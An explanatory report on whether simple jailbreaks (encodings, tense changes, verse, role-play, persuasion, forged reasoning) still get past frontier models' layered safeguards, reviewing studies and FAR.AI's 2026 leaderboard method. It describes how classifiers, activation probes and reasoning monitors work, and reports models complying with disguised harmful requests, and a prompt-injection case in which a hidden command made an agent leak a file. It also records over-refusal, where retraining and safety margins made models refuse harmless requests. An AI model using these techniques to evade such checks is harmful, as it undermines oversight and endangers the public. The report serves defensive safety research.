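# Do simple prompt tricks defeat the safeguards of the newest AI models?

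## What protects a frontier model, and what counts as a simple way round it?

Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text. The most capable, called frontier models, can now help with specialist work in biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of that help would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks take experts days to build, but others need little more than a rewording, an encoding, a role-play or a different description of the task. This report is about whether these simple changes still work on the newest models.

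Whether simple prompt tricks work varies sharply by developer and by kind of harm. Tricks that get past the safeguards on one company's flagship model fail on another's, and a model's safeguards can block them for requests about biology but not for requests about cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that any system can withstand every jailbreak.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the gap between developers in July 2026 by running the same jailbreaks against four flagship models. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. Even so, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full robustness to jailbreaks as "probably impossible" for any AI model.

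### One request, from prompt to review

Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has described its safeguards in some detail. The company released it on June 9, 2026, and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, but the two products differ in their safeguards.

Suppose a user pastes in a program's source code and asks for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the program to take it over. The request is first checked by a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. Text the user never typed can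 therefore trigger a block.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first cybersecurity check in Fable 5 as a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text) rather than filtering the words of the prompt. The probe screens all traffic, and whatever it flags goes to a language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The "input" check and the monitoring of internal signals, which accounts of layered safeguards usually list separately, therefore partly overlap in Fable 5.

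Anthropic trained the cyber classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, including variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that attack a system to find its weak points. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "constitution", a written set of rules for telling permitted content from content the classifier should catch. Staff use those rules to develop training data for the classifier.

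The line is hard to draw because much of this work is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. A search for flaws in a program looks the same whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic deals with this by adding a safety margin, where the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

If a classifier fires on the exploit request, Fable 5 does not answer it. Anthropic's apps instead pass the request to a weaker Opus model and tell the user which model replied. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Offensive cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology, chemistry or building frontier language models go to Opus 5. Software that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with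 a reason code, unless its developer has turned on the fallback to another model. Requests that try to extract Fable 5's own reasoning are never passed to another model.

Because of the handover, a user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. Opus can respond to many of these requests, but without the extra capability that Anthropic wants to withhold. Opus also has its own safeguards, so the exploit request may fail again.

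A request that triggers no classifier still has to get past the model's refusal training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic's guidance for programmers distinguishes this kind of refusal from a classifier's. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards it adds at deployment, which gives some idea of what refusal training does alone. On single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, 97.09% of the model's responses gave no harmful help. Those areas cover ordinary misuse, so we can infer little from the figure about a determined attacker in biology or cybersecurity, but it does show that a model can turn away most ordinary harmful requests without the outer layers.

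Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can use a monitor to check it. FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because the reasoning may reveal that a model is about to comply with a harmful request, even when the answer will be encoded or translated. The report also recommends probes on the model's activations, which can be harder to fool than a text filter because they depend on how the model has interpreted the request.

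Classifiers also check the answer as the model produces it. If harmful content starts to appear, the system can stop the reply midway. The help page explains how Anthropic bills for the part the user has already received.

The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, with an exception for some eligible organisations. The reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of a request until one gets through, and each attempt may look unremarkable on its own. Automated systems search the stored data first, and a small group of approved reviewers can then read what those systems flag. Anthropic keeps the data for longer if it falls under a safety investigation.

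### Kinds of jailbreak, and how to count them

A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field. The threshold for "most" varies. Timm and colleagues required a technique to succeed on at least 75% of the test requests (54 of 72) in at least one of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Anthropic gives no percentage. In its cyber testing, a universal jailbreak is one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and the tasks include long jobs in which the model uses tools over many steps.

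The same finding can be classified differently under these definitions, so two groups that report no universal jailbreak under different definitions have ruled out different things. Before the launch, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic counted this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI scores only chat answers, so a technique that only gets questions answered could pass its test in full.

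A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic also has a milder category, the minor jailbreak, for techniques that get into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, but don't reach the behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. It classes the bypass that preceded Fable 5's June 2026 suspension as minor.

Jailbreaks can also be static or adaptive. A static jailbreak is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic, changes its prompts in response to what the target model does. By their definition, a jailbreak is still static if another AI system rewrites the prompt, as long as that system never receives the target's reply. A follow-up message written beforehand is static too. Adaptive attacks take more effort because each one needs a long series of queries to the live model, but they can succeed against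 well-defended models on which static jailbreaks stop making progress. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its July test, so a clean result there is evidence only about static jailbreaks.

Safeguards are usually measured by attack success rate, which takes two forms. One is the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak works, as in FAR.AI's 75%. The other is the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in red-teaming, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. A low per-attempt rate can mislead. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred of them leave a trail that account review can detect, but a per-attempt rate should still be read alongside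 the number of attempts an attacker can make.

Both rates also depend on what the testers count as success. FAR.AI's human graders judged the substance of a reply and ignored its tone. They counted a reply as a jailbreak if it opened with an apology and then gave usable instructions, but not if it began by agreeing and never delivered the content.

A screenshot of one bad answer doesn't prove that someone has found a reusable technique. Language models vary their replies from one run to the next, so the answer may be luck, and the same approach may fail on a neighbouring topic. Serious attacks also tend to involve several stages. A network intruder has to find a way in, gain control, move between machines and get the data out. With only jailbreaks that work on narrow requests, the intruder would need a new one for each stage the safeguards block. In Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays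 outsiders for jailbreaks, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes. Both were on simpler tasks and needed reframing or extra tooling specific to the question.

How serious a jailbreak is also depends on how much the answer helps the attacker. If a weaker model or a search engine would have supplied the same information, the safeguard has still failed, but the attacker has gained almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Scope should not decide the grade alone, though. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity, but a narrow jailbreak is enough for an attacker if it unlocks the one step they are missing.

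### What "simple" means here

A way round the safeguards counts as simple if a person can build it from public material and use it through the ordinary chat window or programming interface, without specialist skill, much money or access to the model's internals. Much of what FAR.AI used fits that description. Most of its building blocks came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI estimates in its announcement that a person could find some of the ones that worked in about fifteen minutes of searching.

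The $58 figure assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for combining the building blocks and testing the results. Timm and colleagues offer it as a way to compare models and don't claim that an outsider would pay that amount. The building blocks are simple, but the software that sorts through thousands of combinations is less so. A jailbreak that the testing firm Trajectory Labs built against Fable 5's safeguards, running on Opus 4.8, goes well beyond what counts as simple. It relied on custom software and repeated refinement, and the firm needed five days just to adapt it from an earlier version of the safeguards to the one Anthropic launched.

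Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals or run it without classifiers. Neither method is a prompt trick, so both fall outside this question, but prompting such a model in the normal way is still within it. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, 98–100% of the time in every field it tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

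### Why developers use several layers

Layered safeguards, or defence in depth, combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Timm and colleagues compare them to an airliner that can land safely after losing an engine. The comparison undersells the idea a little, because safeguards fail under attack, not by accident as engines do. A better argument for layering is that a jailbreak has to achieve several things at once.

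An attacker can encode a request so that a text filter will not recognise it, but the request is useless unless the model can decode it. Once the model has done so, the harmful meaning may show up in the activations, where a probe can detect it. If the model reasons in writing, a monitor can read the plan there. The answer must also contain the dangerous content in some form, so an output classifier may catch it. Chaining encodings or similar transformations tended to produce text that the models could not parse, so FAR.AI applied at most one per prompt. In the ideal case, where three layers of protection each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand would get past all three.

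Layers also give the developer time to respond. Anthropic said at the launch that it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and resource-intensive enough for the company to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. On this view, a classifier is useful even when it eventually fails, because the attacker had to make many failed attempts first, and those attempts remain in the stored data. The developer can then retrain the classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did within about two weeks in June 2026.

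These layers protect only the model that has them. An attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can take the same request to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

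## Why does rewording or reformatting a request change the answer?

A transformation changes the form of a request but keeps its aim. The same request can be written in cipher, in Italian, as a question about history or as a poem. A person who understood all four versions would usually give the same answer to each, but language models often don't, because of how they learn to refuse.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, and it picks up languages, file formats and ciphers along the way. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. The refusal part works from examples, and nobody can write down every possible phrasing of a harmful request. The model therefore has to generalise from a few examples of each harmful behaviour, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) explain in *Does Refusal Training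 in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and much of the later work builds on it. The paper tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use both explanations.

Wei and colleagues called one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user tells the model to open its reply with cheerful agreement. The model follows that instruction because it is harmless in itself. A refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, given the text the model was trained on, so the model goes on to give the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the opening. GPT-4 gave harmful answers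 to 22% of 32 test requests with an agreeable opening, compared with 6% with a neutral greeting and 3% with no trick. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but a similar test also supported this explanation. Rules that banned the usual vocabulary of refusals led to harmful answers for 25% of the requests, while reversing those rules led to none.

The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The best-known example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had probably learned to read Base64 from the web, but its refusal training probably contained no requests written that way, so it could follow an encoded request without having learned to refuse one.

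A developer can close a gap in coverage by adding the missing form to the training data, though someone may then find another. Competing objectives are harder to train away because the developer wants the model to be helpful and obedient as well as safe.

Neither explanation is settled. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only test each explanation by building attacks from it and seeing whether the attacks worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as "a prominent hypothesis" and the causes as insufficiently understood. Many jailbreaks also draw on both. The strongest single attack in the 2023 tests combined several simple tricks and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning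 Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety training.

### Encodings, character noise and other languages

Researchers have no agreed list of ways to reword or reformat a request. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism, while FAR.AI's catalogue for its July 2026 test lists 67 techniques. A few broad families are enough to show why the form of a request affects the answer.

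Encodings and character noise alter the letters of a request but leave the words recoverable. A user might swap letters for digits, put separators between characters or apply a cipher. Mismatched generalisation is the usual explanation, but the 2023 results show its limits. The main Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude v1.3. Swapping letters for lookalike digits and symbols worked on 9% and 0%. With ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, most replies were confused, and Wei and colleagues could not class 62% of GPT-4's replies, or 91% of Claude's, as either a refusal or a harmful answer. An encoding therefore has to be one that the model can read but safety training missed.

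Best-of-N jailbreaking, mentioned earlier, makes small changes of this kind at random.

Small models still answer some encoded requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven downloadable models locally in November 2026, with 50 prompts for each family of attack. Prompts in the obfuscation family, which mixed encodings with other languages, drew at least partly harmful replies 62% of the time, compared with 8% for direct requests.

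The 62% figure should be heavily discounted, because only 7% of the replies to obfuscated prompts contained usable harmful content. The rest of the 62% were partial answers, with heavy caveats or missing detail. The judge was another language model that nobody had yet checked against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. An earlier, rule-based judge had done worse. It looked for stock refusal phrases typed with straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful jailbreaks. All seven models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the results describe older models even though the test is recent.

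Translation replaces all the words at once. If the refusal examples are mostly in English, translation should also exploit mismatched generalisation, and Xu and colleagues list multilingual prompts among the attacks that exploit gaps in a model's training. But refusals seem to carry over between languages better than between some other forms of a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier work in which safety training generalised to other languages, and contrast it with their own results on tense. Niloy and Rahaman report no separate figure for translation. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in seven languages, but it used ordinary harmful requests and did not test translation as a disguise, so the results don't show whether translation gets past the safeguards of newer models.

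### Tense, verse and fiction

Putting a request in the past tense leaves every word readable but turns a request for instructions into a question about what people once did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, 20 times each, and counted a request as a success if any of the 20 attempts produced an unsafe reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single attempt was enough for 57%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 0% to 53%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

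The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Refusal training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. Or the models may treat a question about history as more innocent than a question about plans, which is often a reasonable inference about people.

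The same study provides some of the most direct evidence for the coverage explanation. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on past-tense requests paired with refusals. When these pairs made up 5% of the extra training data, the attack's success rate on requests held back for testing was 0%, compared with 74% for the original model. But the model also became too cautious, refusing 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. When the pairs made up only 2% of the data, the model refused 6% of the harmless requests, and the attack still worked 24% of the time.

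Past-tense requests also succeeded 78% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, although many of the answers were less useful to an attacker. All of these results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Because the weakness was so easy to fix, the results are a poor guide to whether changing the tense would work on a flagship model of late 2026.

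Rewriting a request as verse changes its rhythm, its vocabulary and often its apparent subject, since a poem can describe a procedure through metaphor. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. The first test used 20 handmade poems in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction, and sent each poem to each model once. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

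They then had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. This is the better experiment, because it compares every poem with the same request in prose and doesn't depend on the skill of the people writing the poems. The overall share of unsafe replies rose from 8% to 43%, with enormous differences between developers:

| Developer | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
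|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

The word "universal" in the title overstates the results, since averages of 9% and 5% are far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. For Claude Haiku 4.5, verse even lowered the rate, from 2.3% to 0.6%. The definition of an unsafe reply is also fairly broad, covering any reply that goes along with a harmful request, even if its content is useless. Three language models decided most cases by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600.

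Bisconti and colleagues favour a version of mismatched generalisation, in which models learn to refuse harmful requests in prose but verse falls outside their training. Their experiment can't show which part of a poem makes the attack succeed, because metaphor, metre and narrative all changed together. Verse had already been used as a disguise in the 2023 study, where a poem-based attack worked on 12% of requests to both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. All 25 models in the 2025 study predate the 2026 flagship models, and the researchers did not examine extra filters around the models.

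A fictional framing keeps the request in plain prose but attributes the words to someone else. In a role-play, the user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. This mostly exploits competing objectives, because playing the part well means breaking the rules. Document completion asks for an article or an encyclopaedia entry instead of an answer. Wei and colleagues class this as mismatched generalisation, because the model was trained on a great many web pages but its safety training may never have included requests to write one. Asking for Wikipedia-style text worked for 38% of their requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3.

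Role-play showed the same split in 2023. The most successful persona prompt circulating at the time worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless question in that format. The training did not protect it against other disguises, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks in the study worked.

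Persona prompts have since become less effective, even on small open models. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, they drew at least partly harmful replies 14% of the time, compared with 53% for hypothetical, fictional or educational framings. One plausible reason is that developers can easily include famous personas in training data, whereas many legitimate requests also use phrases like "for a story" or "for a class". Rates for these framings again varied widely between models, from 18% for Llama 3 8B to 94% for Mistral 7B. The doubts about the judge also apply to these figures.

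### Persuasion and a changed task description

A persuasive prompt leaves the request unchanged and adds a social reason to comply. The best-known experiments come from a team at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, that included the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the seven principles of influence that Cialdini had described in people. The team held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control. For example, a famous AI developer vouched for the user in one version, and someone with no knowledge of AI did so in the other. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 33% with the control prompts to 72% with the persuasive ones.

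*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) was a larger follow-up on newer models, with 126,000 conversations across Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. An appeal to authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Commitment, where the user first got an answer about an easier, related substance and then asked about the real one, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

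The average lift fell from 39 points to 16, but the second study used different models and a harder request, so the drop doesn't measure how much models improved in a year. The team used a pilot to choose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is sensible for detecting an effect, but it means the baseline of about a third partly reflects that selection, and the 51% isn't an estimate of how often these models would help with a serious weapon. All three models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

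Ordinary differences in framing seem to have mattered at least as much as the persuasion principles under test. The control prompts contained no deliberate persuasion, covered the same substances and went to the same models, yet average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on which principle they were the control for. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was just the bare question, and models complied 47% of the time. When the authority prompt put the question in a scene with a famous chemist, models complied 35% of the time. That was higher than for the matching control, which had a stranger instead of the chemist, but lower than for the bare question.

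Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess is that models learn human habits of deference and reciprocity from text, and that human feedback then rewards them for being agreeable. This is close to the competing objectives explanation, with helpfulness extended to include giving in to social pressure. Commitment may also work simply because the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar question when the user makes the real request.

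Rewording a request can change the task it describes while leaving the material the same. Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code", according to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Competing objectives fits this better than a gap in coverage, because repairing code is one of the main things developers train these models to do.

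Other changes of task are more superficial, such as asking for the answer as structured data. In 2023, this worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 9% of requests to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues treat unusual output formats as another gap in safety training. Similarly, one of the controls in the 2026 Wharton study presented the question as a request to chemistry software. Compliance was 54%, only a little above the 47% for the question alone.

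### Style as a clue to who is speaking

Some attacks make text seem to come from a different source. A language model receives a conversation as one stream, with hidden markers showing which parts come from the developer, the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. These parts carry different authority. For instance, a model should treat a web page as information but act on the conclusions of its own reasoning.

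In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed that models rely heavily on a passage's style to judge where it came from, and tend to follow the style when it conflicts with the markers that label its source. They call this role confusion. To demonstrate it, they took 313 harmful requests and added text that imitated a model's private reasoning and concluded that an answer was allowed. The six OpenAI models they tested all resisted direct requests and standard jailbreaks at least 96% of the time, but the imitation succeeded about 60% of the time on average. It worked on more than 80% of requests to o4-mini and to OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models, and on 17–52% of requests to the three GPT-5 models.

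The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63%. The researchers then had another model rephrase the forged passages, keeping the argument but removing the typical mannerisms of the target model's reasoning. This rewording cut the jailbreak's average success rate from 61% to 10%.

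A rephrasing might weaken a passage in some other way, so the team also examined the models' activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different speakers and trained a probe to identify the marker from the activations. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the markers' effect. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words.

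The researchers also used this measurement to sort 626 forged passages by how strongly the model registered them as its own reasoning. Passages in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 90% of the time. Together with the restyling test, this is good evidence that style is a cause of the attacks' success. But the probes covered only four downloadable models, with between 20 and 120 billion weights (parameters), so we don't know whether the largest flagship models work the same way inside.

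Role confusion doesn't fit neatly under either of the 2023 explanations. The forged text is in plain English, which safety training covers. It works because models rely on their own reasoning, as developers want them to. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes the problem hard to train away, because a model that learns to rely less on anything that sounds like reasoning, without being able to tell whose it is, will also rely less on its own.

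A statement in the text about its source has a similar effect. The team hid a command to leak a file in web pages that an AI agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around the command. The attack worked 2% of the time when the model identified the command least strongly as the user's words, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. This is prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user through the model, so the figures don't directly apply to users who ask for harmful help themselves.

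### Do smarter models solve the problem?

More capable models are sometimes better at detecting that a poem about a baker is really about something else. The persona prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 in 2023 worked on 97% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reasoning text from models in the 2026 Wharton study occasionally included a remark that the user was trying to flatter the model.

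But a disguise helps an attacker only if the model can understand it, and stronger models understand more disguises. With the main Base64 attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests, because it could not understand the encoded text, while GPT-4 did so for 34%. Wei and colleagues predicted that this pattern would continue, and that safety training would have to cover each new cipher models learned to read.

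Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of Claude models' answers. It used questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, and 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Much of the gap came from decoding, because Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The results show that confusion protects strong models much less than weak ones. They don't show that Opus is easier to jailbreak, because the study measured the quality of the answers, not how often the models refused.

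Some of that protection remains for harder work. Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 22% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% of its performance. Longer and more elaborate prompts also reduce accuracy more, so an attacker who adds more disguises still gets a worse answer.

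It is less clear whether larger models give in more often. Bisconti and colleagues describe a "scale paradox" in which smaller models are better at resisting requests written as verse. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern. In the 1,200-request test, the full model gave unsafe replies to 6.1% of the poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. They suggest that small models may fail to understand the metaphor, or may refuse whatever looks odd. But their results include plenty of exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an unsafe-reply rate of 9%, compared with 23% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also did slightly better than the smaller Scout, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely differed from Flash-Lite.

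Other comparisons of model size are just as mixed. *JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families of downloadable models. In Niloy and Rahaman's test of seven small models, the bigger ones tended to do better, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust to harmful text inserted directly into its reasoning, though an ordinary chat user can't insert text there. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that one computer-optimised attack succeeded against DeepSeek models 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. GPT models deteriorated less with size, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training.

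The developer seems to matter more than the size of the model. Bisconti and colleagues reached that conclusion about requests written in verse, and FAR.AI's cost estimates also support this view, since they differ enormously between highly capable flagships. Developers can make safeguards keep up with the model's abilities, which Wei and colleagues called "safety-capability parity". A filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a request written in it, even if the model understands the request. The activation probe in Fable 5 is one way to narrow the gap between the safeguards and the model.

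## What happened when four flagship models faced the same simple jailbreaks in July 2026?

Most of the studies in the previous section tested one kind of rewording, often on older or smaller models. For its leaderboard study, FAR.AI combined many kinds of simple technique and ran the same 1,500 combinations against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Hundreds of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok or Gemini, but none were for Claude or GPT.

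### How FAR.AI built the jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues started with their catalogue of 67 techniques. They took the idea behind each published prompt and wrote a new version that could be used with any request. They avoided copying the prompts word for word because developers tend to patch those once they circulate.

Twenty-three of the techniques are core strategies, which contain the harmful request, for instance as part of a document the model has to complete. Another 21 are augmentations, which add context or pressure around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The rest are 17 transformations, such as encodings, and six follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply. A finished jailbreak has one core strategy, any compatible set of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. These rules still allow more than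 100 million combinations.

A program picked 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly across the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 by hand, also spread evenly across the strategies. They favoured techniques with a good record and left out those that rarely help, but did not tailor the set to any model or field. The random set therefore shows what someone could achieve with the software and no skill, and comparing it with the expert set shows how much experience adds.

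FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discussed the results in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that most of the techniques would fail alone but that combining them gets past the safeguards. Many of the effective ones were not technical, and he compared using them to socially engineering a gullible person.

### The requests and the three-stage filter

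The test used 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, 72 in each of five fields. Half were technical questions that gave no reason for asking and would be dangerous to answer no matter who asked. Two specialists rated each of these questions, and they disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has many industrial and educational uses. The other half were less technical but openly stated a harmful aim, and no outside specialist reviewed them.

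Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million prompts across the four models. Timm and colleagues used a three-stage filter instead, and applied it separately to each model and field:

1. Each combination faced eight requests and had to work on at least four.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the field and had to work on at least 75% of them, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

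The early stages should rarely discard a good jailbreak by chance. One that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. Gleave judges each field separately because different people attack in different fields; for example, someone building ransomware gains nothing from help with explosives.

FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without any jailbreak. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one of the 360 requests at least once, and Grok answered 15, all of them technical questions. When the team separately asked the models to label each request as harmful or harmless, they either labelled it harmful or refused to engage, except for one request that Grok labelled harmless. The models that later failed could therefore recognise these requests as harmful, at least when nothing disguised them.

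### How reliable the grading was

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a jailbreak. Some developers now train models to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal, which a cruder grader could count as a jailbreak.

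Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the grader, whose labels matched theirs on 89.0% of the replies. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the safe replies as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so its errors mostly made models look safer than they were. Agreement was 86% before the team rechecked the 84 replies on which grader and human had disagreed. The 89.0% figure slightly overstates agreement because rechecking only those replies could raise it but not lower it.

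The successes the grader missed could have a large effect on the results, because a jailbreak has to score 75% to count as universal. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, and one that worked on 90% of requests would fall short at about 69%. The misses probably cluster among borderline replies, so strong jailbreaks may lose less than this. Even so, the numbers of jailbreaks found for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

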